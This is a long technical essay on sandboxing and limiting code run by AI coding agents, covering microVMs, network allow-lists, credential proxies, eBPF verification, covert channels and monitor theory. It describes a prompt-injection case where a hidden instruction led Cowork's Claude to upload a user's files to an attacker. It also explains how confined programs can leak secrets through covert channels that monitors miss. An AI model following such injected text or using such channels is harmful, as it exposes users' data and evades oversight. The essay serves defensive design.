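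Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor that Amazon built for its cloud services. Its designers reported in 2020 that a microVM starts running the customer's code in under 125 ms and adds less than 5 MB of memory, and that one host can create up to 150 a second. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, an older and more general monitor, has more than 1.4 million. The designers also confined Firecracker itself with namespaces, a cgroup and a seccomp filter that allows only 24 system calls, so an attacker who takes over the monitor is still inside a sandbox. The main weakness was disk speed, at about 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000.

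*Kata Containers* runs each container or group of related containers in a virtual machine, while the operator keeps using ordinary container tools. Its overhead depends on the virtual machine monitor, which can be Firecracker or QEMU. In the Firecracker designers' tests, QEMU's memory overhead was about 131 MB per virtual machine.

A 125 ms delay hardly matters when running a single sort, but an agent that made 400 tool calls and booted a new microVM for each would spend 50 seconds waiting for them to start. Agent services therefore usually keep one sandbox for a whole session or start sandboxes in advance.

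### What coding agents use

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the boundaries around their products in some detail:

| Product | Where the code runs | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | the user's computer | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux |
| Claude Cowork | the user's computer | a full virtual machine |
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor |
| Codex | the user's computer | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux |
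| Codex cloud | OpenAI's servers | isolated containers |

Seatbelt is the sandbox built into macOS, and bubblewrap is a small Linux tool that sets up namespaces. Codex has changed how it sandboxes programs on Linux. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that it used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now lists bubblewrap with seccomp as the default.

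Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork because most of its users aren't programmers and can't be expected to judge shell commands. This strong isolation caused two problems. The first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

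By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox that lets them write only to the project and temporary folders and gives them no network access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that programs started by Codex, such as `git` and test runners, inherit these limits. In Claude Code, the user has to turn the sandbox on. If it can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. Claude can also ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and in the most permissive mode the retry goes ahead without a prompt. Administrators can turn off both exceptions.

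By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can still read almost every file on the computer, including files that hold passwords and access keys. According to Anthropic, the sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's own file tools and outside tool servers follow separate rules. To confine everything, Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code inside a container or a similar boundary.

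Both products protect certain files even inside folders that the agent can write to. Claude Code, for example, blocks changes to its own settings, the shell's startup files and the scripts that `git` runs automatically. Without this protection, a confined command could plant code that runs later with the user's full access.

These local sandboxes mainly limit what a command can access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two boundaries, one for files and one for the network, and OpenAI describes Codex's sandbox in similar terms. Neither boundary stops an endless loop or a fork bomb. To get the caps from the sorting example, a user could run the agent in a cgroup, or in a container or virtual machine with its own limits.

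Operators who run agents on many machines often set such caps. Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system for running containers across a cluster of machines. Kubernetes (2026) introduced Agent Sandbox, a project for managing long-lived isolated environments for agents. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* page describes it as an orchestrator that leaves isolation to gVisor or Kata Containers. In Podala Narasimha's example configuration, a sandbox uses gVisor and gets one processor core, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary disk space. The guest runs without administrator rights and can't change the system files.

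Agent Sandbox deals with slow starts by keeping a pool of sandboxes already running. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) reports that the pool cuts the wait to less than a second, and describes a setting that deletes a sandbox at a fixed time. Google Cloud claims that its version can hand out 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster, 90 percent of them within 200 ms. The 200 ms figure measures how quickly a user receives a sandbox from the pool, so it isn't comparable with Firecracker's boot time.

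### Network allow-lists

Some guests need a network connection, for example to download a library. A common solution is to block direct connections and send traffic through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved addresses. Claude Code on Linux runs each sandboxed command in a network namespace with no connection of its own, and the list of approved domains starts empty. Programs that can't use the proxy, including most database clients, can't connect even to an approved address.

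OpenAI (2026) published part of the domain list it uses for its own staff. It allows OpenAI's domains and a Microsoft login service, blocks a text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Kubernetes' *Warm Pool Quickstart* includes a stricter template that allows outgoing traffic only for DNS, the system that turns domain names into addresses. This can still leave a small gap, because a guest can hide data in the names it looks up if those requests reach servers outside the cluster.

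By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the domain name that the guest supplies but doesn't decrypt the connection. Anthropic acknowledges that a program may therefore be able to supply an approved name and still reach a different server. A stricter proxy can decrypt and inspect the traffic, but it then handles everything the guest sends, including passwords, in unencrypted form.

An approved domain can also allow actions the operator didn't intend. Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers to work, so its list included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the user's folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's servers under the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the approved list.

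Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the key issued to that virtual machine. It now recommends treating each entry on an allow-list as a capability, because the entry gives the guest access to every function at that address. By this standard, approving a large site where anyone can open an account and upload files is close to approving uploads to strangers. The list must also be enforced. In 2026, some AI tests ran with internet access that their designers believed was off.

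### Keeping credentials outside

A guest can't read a password or access key that never enters its sandbox. Codex cloud applies this rule by running each task in two phases. During setup, the environment can use the network and the user's secrets to install what the project needs. OpenAI's system removes the secrets before the agent starts.

If a task needs a credential while the agent is working, the guest can hold a worthless placeholder, and a proxy outside the guest can replace it with the real key in requests to approved addresses. Willison describes this method in Deno Sandbox, a hosted service for running untrusted code. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* guidance recommends a similar arrangement, and Claude Code offers it as an option that requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic. If a Claude Code user doesn't specify where a key may go, the proxy inserts it into requests to every approved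 domain, so a long allow-list weakens the protection.

A placeholder prevents the guest from copying the real key, but the guest could still misuse it, for example by deleting a project on a code-hosting site if the key allows that. The cloud version of Claude Code therefore adds a check for `git`. According to Anthropic, the guest has only a limited credential for a proxy, which verifies details such as the branch the guest wants to change before it attaches the real key and forwards the request.

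## Third view: prove the limit before the program runs

The third view is that a checker should work out a limit from the code before the program runs, and reject any program for which it can't. When a guest is known to finish, the host never has to stop it partway, so a correct program can't lose its work because someone set its budget too low. The runtime also doesn't have to count instructions, so the guest runs at full speed.

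The case for proving the limit first is strongest where stopping a program is dangerous. A program inside the kernel may hold a lock that other parts of the kernel need. If the kernel kills the program without releasing the lock, the whole machine can freeze. A Wasm guest is much easier to discard, because it has its own memory.

The price is that any such checker has to refuse some programs that would finish, because of the halting problem.

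### How Linux checks programs for its own kernel

*eBPF* lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic or record what other programs do. Linux has had it since 2014, according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024). A *verifier* checks each program as it loads, and the kernel then compiles it into machine code.

The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes two steps:

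1. The verifier maps every jump in the program. It rejects programs with instructions that can never run and, in the version this page describes, programs with loops.
2. It starts at the first instruction and follows every path the program could take. It simulates each instruction and keeps track of what each register, a small storage slot in the processor, could hold.

For example, register R1 starts with a pointer to the program's input. If the program copies R1 into R2, the verifier records that R2 holds a valid pointer too. If the program adds R1 to itself, the verifier treats the result as a plain number, because the sum of two addresses isn't a valid address.

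The eBPF verifier no longer bans all loops. According to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023), Linux 5.3 introduced bounded loops, which the verifier accepts if it can prove that they end.

The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* gives the main limits. The verifier explores at most 1 million instructions. A program from a user without special privileges can contain at most 4,096 instructions, and every program gets 512 bytes of stack. The verifier also limits successive branches, nested calls and the number of states it stores, but the page gives no figures for these. The only way to know whether a program will pass is to try to load it.

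The limit of a million covers the instructions the verifier inspects on every path, according to eBPF Docs, so branches use it up quickly. Twenty yes-or-no branches in a row can create 2²⁰ paths, which is just over a million. The verifier avoids much of this work by skipping the rest of a path once it reaches a state equivalent to one it has already checked. Most eBPF programs are also small enough to stay well within the limit.

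The million-line sort would not, because a verifier that followed its 20 million comparisons one by one would give up long before the end.

### Code that arrives with its own proof

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed *proof-carrying code*, which moves the hard work from the host to whoever supplies the program. Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking a finished one is simple:

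1. The host publishes a policy, such as a rule that the program may use only its own memory and take at most a certain number of steps.
2. The producer supplies the program together with a proof that it follows the policy.
3. The host works out from the program what must be true for the policy to hold, and checks that the proof establishes it.
4. If the proof passes, the host runs the program without further checks.

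The host doesn't have to trust the producer. If someone changes the program in transit, either the proof is no longer valid and the host rejects the program, or the changed program still follows the policy. The trusted computing base includes the small checker but not the much larger software that searched for the proof.

Dall'Olio (2026), in *CrossCheck I*, applies the same division of labor to resource use. An untrusted tool supplies a certificate with the program, and a checker uses it to confirm a limit on the resources the program will use. The rules for calculating this limit are decades old. The limit for consecutive steps is the sum of their limits, the limit for a branch is the larger of its two sides' limits, and the limit for a loop is its maximum number of iterations times the most that any one iteration can use.

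To limit the number of turns, the certificate gives a *potential*, a number that drops by at least one on every turn and can't fall below zero while the loop is still running. Suppose a program counts the names that begin with A in a list of at most 1,000 names. It uses two instructions to set up, six per turn to fetch and test a name, and one more when a name matches. The potential is the number of names left, which starts at 1,000 or less. The limit is therefore

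2 + 1,000 × (6 + max(1, 0)) = 7,002 instructions.

The checker accepts the program with this limit. The certificate includes the multipliers needed to derive each inequality from the ones before it, so the checker needs only whole-number arithmetic. Dall'Olio proved in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that no possible run of a program can exceed the limit in an accepted certificate. The paper reports no measurements of how many real programs get a certificate.

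Another harmless loop runs while x is greater than zero, each time subtracting y from x and then adding 1 to y. If y starts below zero, x grows at first, but y eventually becomes positive and x then falls until the loop ends. (This ignores numbers too large for the machine to store.) Starting from x = 1,000 and y = 0, the loop takes only 46 turns.

A checker that accepts only linear potentials, of the form ax + by + c, has to reject this loop if x and y can start at any value. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Each iteration lowers the potential by ay − b. If a isn't zero, the potential doesn't fall for some values of y. If a is zero, b has to be negative for the potential to fall, but then the potential drops below zero once y is large enough, even if x is still positive and the loop is still running.

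A more flexible checker can accept the loop by using two potentials in turn. The first is −y, which falls until y is positive, and the second is x, which falls from then on. Each such extension accepts more programs, but none accepts every program that finishes.

### Languages that cannot loop forever

A language can also make endless loops impossible to write. *Starlark*, which Google developed for configuring software builds, looks like Python but has no `while` loops and normally forbids recursion. A `for` loop can only go through a finite collection, which the program can't lengthen while the loop is running. Every program therefore finishes without anyone having to supply a proof.

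A program that is guaranteed to finish may still take a long time. Four nested loops over a list of 1,000 names take a trillion iterations. A program that doubles a piece of text 40 times would produce more than a trillion characters, so it runs out of memory before it finishes.

The *Common Expression Language* (CEL) is even smaller. Google designed it for short conditions, such as "every name in this list has fewer than 64 characters." Kubernetes uses CEL for rules that check its users' settings, and estimates how much computation some of these rules could require before accepting them. It assigns each operation an amount of work and multiplies that by the list's maximum possible length. The estimate is low if the settings allow at most 1,000 names. If they set no maximum, Kubernetes uses the length of the longest list that could fit in a request, and may reject the same rule even though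 every real list is short.

Kubernetes also tracks the cost while a rule runs, so it doesn't rely on the estimate alone.

A model could write in such a language whenever the task allows it. Starlark even has a built-in sorting function. But it can't open a file unless the host adds a function for that, and its guarantee doesn't cover added functions. It also can't replace the compilers and test suites that coding agents run.

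### Refusals, loose limits and bugs

Checkers often reject correct programs. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu et al., 2023) reports that eBPF developers have to rework correct code until the verifier accepts it, and split large programs to stay within its limits. *Rex* (Jia, Qin et al., 2025) calls the underlying problem the "language-verifier gap", meaning that a program can be safe in its source language and still fail the check on its compiled form. A model may handle this better than a person, because the harness can return the error message and let the model try again.

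Other programs pass with a limit too loose to be useful. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes about 28 million comparisons on a typical shuffled list of a million lines, but an unlucky order can take 500 billion, and a proven limit has to allow for that. Under that limit, a faulty version could do about 18,000 times the usual work without being stopped. Merge sort never needs more than about 20 million comparisons, but to prove a limit that tight, the checker has to be able to express growth of n log₂ n. Dall'Olio's certificates allow limits proportional to the input size or its square, and n log₂ n lies between the two.

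The checker can also be wrong. By 2024 the eBPF verifier had grown to more than 22,000 lines, about 11 times its original size. Jia, Sahu and colleagues searched Linux's change records for 2021 and 2022 and found 22 security-related bugs in the verifier. One let unprivileged users calculate addresses that the verifier should have blocked. They could then read and write any part of the kernel's memory and take over the machine. The paper also notes that kernel developers have rejected uses of eBPF that would let unprivileged users load programs. This means that the verifier's maintainers don't rely on it against hostile authors, which matters for running unread code.

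### Should run-time checks replace the verifier?

Jia and colleagues argue that even a perfect verifier would not be enough, because eBPF programs do much of their work by calling *helper functions*, ordinary kernel functions that the verifier doesn't check. They are much like the host calls of a Wasm guest. Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and about a third could call more than 500 other kernel functions. The researchers counted 18 security-related bugs in helpers over the same two years.

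They also showed that the verifier doesn't guarantee that a program will finish in a reasonable time. They wrote a program with nested calls to a helper that repeats a piece of code a given number of times. The program passed the verifier, and they ran it for 800 seconds while it blocked other work in the kernel. They calculated that a more elaborate version could run for millions of years.

They propose writing kernel extensions in the safe part of Rust. A trusted compiler would check memory use and sign the result, and the kernel would verify the signature. A timer in the kernel would stop programs that ran too long. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is stopping a program safely, because the kernel has to release every lock and other resource the program holds, and the cleanup itself must not fail.

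Other researchers would keep the verifier. *Fast, Flexible, and Practical Kernel Extensions* (Dwivedi, Iyer and Kashyap) uses it to check how an extension interacts with the kernel, and leaves the extension's own correctness to run-time checks. *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!* (Solleza, Adam and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of the verifier rejecting programs. It proposes small languages for particular jobs, with compilers that produce only code the verifier accepts, so that programmers never have to deal with the verifier. Neither proposal would make an unsafe helper function safe.

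The two camps are closer than the title of the 2023 paper suggests. Its Rust design still checks memory safety before the program runs, and it relies on trusting the Rust compiler, which is far larger than the eBPF verifier. The main change is that a timer, rather than the verifier, ensures that the program terminates. The 800-second run is good evidence for this change because it shows that a program can pass the verifier's check and still hold up the kernel.

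### Can models supply the proofs?

Models can often tell whether a program will finish, but a host needs proof that it will. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition. When an answer counted only if ten attempts agreed, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have placed second and third among the competition's specialized tools. The competition also requires evidence for every claim that a program can run forever. When the two models made this claim correctly, only about 41 percent of their evidence was valid. They didn't have to prove that a program would finish.

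Models do better when they can revise their proofs in response to a checker. In RAINFALL, a system built by Li and colleagues, a model adds a proposed potential to a C program as extra lines of code. The system then checks that the original code is unchanged, that the added lines state every necessary condition, and that a conventional verifier can prove those conditions. If a check fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

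The loop with x and y shows why this is necessary. In one attempt, the model changed "subtract y" to "subtract 1," which made the proof easy but useless for the original program. In another, its second potential was x − 2 instead of x. The verifier returned a counterexample starting from x = 1 and y = 1, and the model corrected the potential.

RAINFALL, using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proved that 333 of 358 programs finish, 22 more than PROTON 2.1, which won the competition's 2026 termination category. The result may not carry over to the longer programs that agents write, because all 358 programs finish, each has a single loop, and some appear in both test collections.

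A proof that a program finishes doesn't always show how long it can take. A single whole-number potential that starts at 1,000 limits the loop to at most 1,001 turns. The pair −y and x doesn't directly give a limit, because x can grow while −y is falling.

*Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) comes closer to having a model write code together with a proven limit on its running time. It covers search algorithms that propose a solution, receive a score and use that score to choose the next proposal. The model first describes an algorithm in words, then defines it in Lean. It must also define a potential between 0 and 1 that measures the distance from the best solution, and prove that each step has at least a probability p of lowering the potential by ε or more. Further conditions keep steps in the wrong direction rare and small. Together, these requirements ensure that the potential falls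 by at least εp/4 per step on average, so the expected number of steps is at most 4/(εp). If ε and p are both 1/n for a problem of size n, the expected number is at most 4n².

Frontier models completed 12 of 15 runs with a proof that Lean accepted, while two open-weight models completed none. On one problem, a frontier model's algorithm needed a number of steps proportional to n², while a standard algorithm needs exponentially many. When Lehre removed the stages and asked for the algorithm and proof together, the agent copied the random search it had started with or left the proof incomplete.

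A host would still need its own cap, because these limits are averages over random choices and a single run can take longer. They also count only requests for a score, not any other calculation. The model proved a polynomial limit without moving work into this uncounted part in only 9 of the 12 completed runs.

No system published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have a model write ordinary programs together with machine-checked limits on how many instructions they run. Models have written long proofs of other properties. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Code proved one stage of a compiler correct, guided by researchers who wrote none of the proof code. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents proved every theorem in a benchmark for verifying Rust programs, at a median of three minutes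 and about a dollar each. The team, which verifies code for customers, doesn't yet know how well this result carries over to specifications written from scratch.

If proofs of resource use took as long, they would make little sense for a sort that runs once for two seconds. They would be easier to justify for a program that a host runs thousands of times or can't safely stop.

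## Fourth view: a limit on one run does not settle what the system does

A sorting program can stay within its fuel budget, touch only its own folder, come with a proof that it finishes, and still drop every hundredth name from the list. Supporters of the fourth view accept limits on single runs but reject the idea that a system is well behaved because each run in it is limited. Users care about *end-to-end behavior*, meaning what the whole system does to them and its surroundings, and a limit covers only one component for one run. The main arguments come from papers on security and system design published between 1973 and 2009, before language models wrote programs.

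### Leaks through side effects

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Even if the program can read only what the customer gives it, it can do its job badly or pass the data to the program's owner. The customer may notice bad work from the wrong results, but a leak usually leaves no sign. The *confinement problem* is how to ensure that a program can transmit data only to its caller.

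Some leaks are easy to foresee, such as a message to another program or a file in the owner's directory. Others use features that nobody designed for communication. Suppose the operating system stops one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A program can then send a 1 by holding a file open for reading, or a 0 by leaving it closed, and a second program reads the bit by trying to open the file for writing. Two more files act as signals for "bit ready" and "bit received", so the programs can repeat this for as many bits as they like without the sender ever writing to a file.

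Lampson used the term *covert channel* for routes not meant to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on the machine's load. In a simple example from UNC course notes, a program computes for a fixed interval to send a 1 and sleeps for the same interval to send a 0, while a partner watches how busy the machine is. Other programs add noise, but a suitable encoding gets the message through as long as the sending program has some effect on the load.

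A shared resource limit can become a channel for passing information between programs. A technical bulletin for Multics, an early time-sharing system, describes the classic case, in which one program fills a shared resource and another checks whether it is full. Two guests that share a disk quota could do this, so each guest needs its own quota.

A guest can also send information through the amount of fuel it uses. Lampson pointed out that a program can encode data in the bill for its services. A guest with a budget of 20 billion units can choose among almost 20 billion totals. If an outsider sees the exact total for each run, the guest can send up to 34 bits per run, which would be enough to send a 256-bit key in eight runs.

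Lampson's remedy is to let the caller decide what goes into each channel. The host could charge every guest for its full budget, whatever it used. To hide a guest's effect on the load, the host could slow the guest down or add pointless disk reads until its activity matched a fixed pattern. This can take a lot of resources, so for customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting how much a channel can carry instead. With only ten possible prices, the bill could carry just over 3 bits per run, and leaking the same key would take 78 runs.

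Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that a system can close the storage and billing routes with little overhead, but can close covert channels only by slowing down unreasonably. One idea was to give each program a clock that depends only on its own activity, similar to the artificial clock that makes a Wasm run repeatable. But people outside the system can still time its answers with their own clocks.

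### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can only stop the program. Most security mechanisms in operating systems work this way, and so does a fuel counter.

A *trace* is the sequence of steps in one run, which may go on forever. A trace of the sort might begin with opening the list, reading a line and reading another. A *safety property* is a rule that, if broken, is broken at a definite point in a single trace, and nothing the program does later can repair the violation. More exactly, let P be the set of permitted traces. P is a safety property if every forbidden trace t has a finite beginning m such that every trace starting with m is also forbidden.

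Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor watches one run and doesn't know what the program would have done in another. It can therefore enforce only rules that judge each trace by itself.
2. If a program follows a forbidden trace t, the monitor has to stop it after a finite number of steps. Call the steps up to and including the one it refuses m.
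3. The monitor can't see the future, so it would stop every trace that starts with m. If one of those were permitted, the monitor would be stopping a program that obeyed the rule. All of them must therefore be forbidden, which is the definition of a safety property.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "nothing read", switches to "has read" at the first file read, and then blocks every attempt to send. This would stop the program that reads the user's login key and sends it to a stranger, but it would also stop a harmless program that reads the list and then reports its progress. The rule works only if the monitor recognizes every operation that can send a message, and some of these may lie deep inside the system. A program can also signal by making the processor busy, which a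 list of sending operations would probably omit.

Such a monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. One example is a rule that no user may wait more than 60 seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation occurs at a definite moment, but halting the program doesn't stop time from passing, so the user's wait can continue past the limit. If the wait is measured in program steps instead of seconds, halting the program does prevent a violation. Basin et al. (2012) later refined the theory by separating the events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

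When several monitors work together, the program must obey all their rules, so a host can combine a fuel limit with rules for files and the network. The combined rules are still a safety property, however many monitors the host adds.

Schneider's theorem doesn't apply to the checkers in the third view, because they analyze the program's code and can establish facts about all its possible runs. A monitor that observes only one run can't do this.

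### Stopping and answering

A user might want four things from the sorting program: that it stops within N steps, that it eventually answers, that it reveals nothing about a secret, and that the list is correctly sorted. A fuel counter can enforce only the requirement to stop. That is a safety property, because a violation shows as soon as the program takes step N + 1. (In practice the guest may run slightly over its budget before the next check.)

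"Eventually answers" is a *liveness property*, which *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines as a rule that a program can still satisfy after any finite beginning. A sort that has run for a billion steps without writing anything might write the whole list next. The monitor can therefore never detect that the rule is broken, and halting the program ensures that the answer never comes.

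Schneider illustrates this with a shop. After a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything except provide the service. But the program can still do nothing, and the monitor cannot make it act.

A fuel limit replaces the requirement that a program eventually answer with a weaker one, that it either answer or be stopped by the host. The host can enforce this weaker requirement, but the user may end up without a list. A proof that the program finishes shows that it meets the stronger requirement, as long as the host lets it run to the end and the machine keeps working.

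Many real requirements combine a safety property and a liveness property. Clarkson and Schneider cite an earlier theorem that every rule about single traces is a conjunction of the two. In "Sort the list without touching any other file", for example, a monitor can enforce only the part about other files.

### Secrets and comparisons between runs

Suppose the guest can read a private key as well as the list, and the user wants the names alphabetized without regard to capitals, so "De Silva" and "de Silva" can appear in either order. A hostile guest could put the capitalized version first when a bit of the key is 1 and second when it is 0. With 256 such pairs, a correctly sorted file could contain an entire 256-bit key.

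The leak shows only when this run is compared with another on the same list with a different key. *Non-interference*, the requirement that secrets have no effect on what an outsider can observe, applies to the whole set of runs a program could produce. Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements *hyperproperties*. If T is the set of all traces a system can produce, an ordinary property P requires every trace in T to be in P. A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable trace sets, and it requires T to be one of them. A limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

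Ruling out some of a program's runs can violate secrecy, although it can never violate an ordinary property. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with no fixed rule for choosing among them. Whatever the secret is, the output can be 0 or 1. If the runs that choose the constant 0 or 1 are ruled out, the system always outputs the secret.

A fuel limit can create a leak in a similar way. Suppose a program writes the same list whether a secret bit is 0 or 1, but uses 10 million units of fuel when the bit is 0 and 30 million when it is 1. Without a limit, someone who sees only the output learns nothing about the bit. With a limit of 20 million units, the same person sees the list when the bit is 0 and an error when it is 1.

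A monitor that watches one run can't enforce non-interference, but a checker can sometimes prove it. Two traces are enough to show a violation of some forms of non-interference, so the checker can treat two copies of the program as a single system and try to prove a safety property of the pair, for example that two copies with the same list and different keys never produce different output. A host could also test for leaks by running the guest twice with different keys, keeping the list, clock and random numbers the same. Different outputs would reveal a leak, but matching outputs wouldn't rule one out for other keys.

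A stricter rule, that the key never enters the sandbox, is usually easier to enforce. This rule is a safety property. Credentials are kept outside because a guest that never receives the key can't reveal it through the order of names, the bill or the load on the processor. The rule doesn't help when the guest needs the confidential data to do its job, for example when the list of names is itself confidential.

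### A correctly sorted list

Checking the output requires a definition of correct output. For the sort, the output is correct if its lines are in the chosen order and it contains the same lines as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second condition, an empty file would pass. Checking the order of a million lines takes 999,999 comparisons, far fewer than the about 20 million needed to sort them.

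With this definition, "never hands over a wrong list" becomes a safety property. A harness can enforce it by checking the file before the user gets it. A fuel counter can't, because it measures how much the program did without examining the output. Even the harness will pass a useless list if the definition doesn't match what the user wanted, for example if it compares whole lines when the user wanted the names sorted by surname. Many tasks given to coding agents, such as making a website easier to use, have no short definition of a correct result.

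Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explain why such checks belong at the ends of a system. Their main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk can return wrong data, either computer can make a mistake while copying it in memory or crash halfway, and the network can lose or change part of it. A perfectly reliable network would remove only the last of these threats. The program would still have to read the copy back from the disk, calculate a *checksum* (a short number that would almost certainly change if the data did) and compare it with the original's. If the two differ, it tries again.

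Programmers using a network at M.I.T. left out this final check because they assumed that the network's checksums made the whole transfer reliable. The checksums protected data only on its way from one relay computer to the next. One relay had a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while it copied data in its own memory, where no checksum applied. The fault damaged source files of an operating system, and their owners had to find and repair the errors by comparing the files with old printouts. At that rate, a 15 MB list of names would have arrived with about 15 swaps.

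Like the network, the sandbox can work perfectly while the program inside it drops names. A run that ends without a trap shows only that the program ended, much as a delivery receipt shows that a message arrived but not that anyone acted on it.

### A trusted program with someone else's authority

A system can also cause damage even when every program in it stays within its permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

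The compiler was a *confused deputy*, a program that uses the wrong authority when acting for someone else. It had the user's permission to write the debugging output and its own permission to write the statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which permission applied to each write. A list of forbidden file names would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

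Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler holds a separate one for the statistics file. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler, even if they know the file's name. WASI's folder handles follow the same principle.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the software security company Semgrep, predicts that AI agents will create confused deputies on a large scale. Suppose one line in the list of names is an instruction to email the whole list to a stranger. The guest sorts that line like any other and stays within all its limits. If the model then reads the output and has an email tool, this prompt injection may lead it to send the list. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested put trusted and untrusted data into the same context.

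Capabilities alone help less here than they did for the compiler, because the compiler's code can fix in advance which capability it uses for which output, while a model decides each time and the stranger's text may influence its choice. Withholding the email tool during a task that doesn't need it is safer.

### Monitors that hold back actions

Schneider's theorem covers monitors that can only halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor holds back an action while the program continues as if the action had taken place, and carries it out only when the whole sequence of actions so far is acceptable.

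For example, suppose the output file must always contain either nothing or the complete sorted list. A monitor that can only halt the program would have to stop it at its first write, since one line is not the complete list. A monitor that can hold back actions can instead send the writes to a temporary file, check the result, and move the finished file into place in a single step. If the guest runs out of fuel halfway, the user never sees a partial list.

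Ligatti and colleagues call the rules that this method can enforce *infinite renewal properties*. An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the rule that if a program does anything, it must eventually record an audit. The monitor enforces this rule by holding back all the program's actions until the audit appears.

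Even with this method, a monitor can't simulate sending an email if the program needs the reply to continue, and it can't take back an email it has sent. It still observes only one run at a time, so it can't enforce non-interference.

Termination is also outside the class, even though fuel makes every guest stop. Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to leave programs that obey the rule unchanged, but fuel also cuts off some programs that would have finished.

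### The case for partial guarantees

Supporters of the first two views can reply that nobody claimed fuel or a virtual machine proves a program correct. Keeping an endless loop from taking down the host is useful even if the next program returns a wrong list. Pirch and colleagues take a similar position on agents. They consider some agent capabilities insecure by design, but find that well-known operating-system methods can reduce many of the vulnerabilities.

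The older papers support this reply. Lampson was willing to limit a leak when closing it would be impractical, and Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule. They consider a network that loses one message in a hundred. If a file takes 1,000 messages, the chance that they all arrive is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A program that checks only the finished copy would still reject a bad one, but it would need about 23,000 attempts on average. A more reliable network makes this approach practical, but the program still needs the final check.

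Limits on a run also let the harness check the sorted list and act on the result. If the guest never returns, a harness waiting for it can't run the check, and if the guest can overwrite the original file, a failed check may come after the original list is lost. A fuel limit returns control to the harness, and giving the guest read-only access to the input preserves the original list, so the harness can reject a bad result and prompt the model for another program.

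## Should a run be stopped by a count or by a clock?

A runtime can stop an endless loop by counting instructions, while a host that confines native programs usually sets a timer. Holders of the first two views disagree about which to use, and so do people who build Wasm runtimes, since Wasmtime offers both a count and a clock, and the clock slows the guest down less.

### How epochs work

Wasmtime's clock is an *epoch*, a counter that the host advances at regular intervals. It works in four steps:

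1. When the compiler translates the guest, it inserts a check at the start of every function and wherever a loop returns to its head.
2. Before the run, the host gives the guest a deadline, such as 10 ticks after the counter's current value.
3. A separate thread on the host adds 1 to the counter, for example once a millisecond. Many guests can share this counter, but each has its own deadline.
4. At each check, the guest compares the counter with its deadline. Once the counter has reached the deadline, Wasmtime traps or pauses the guest.

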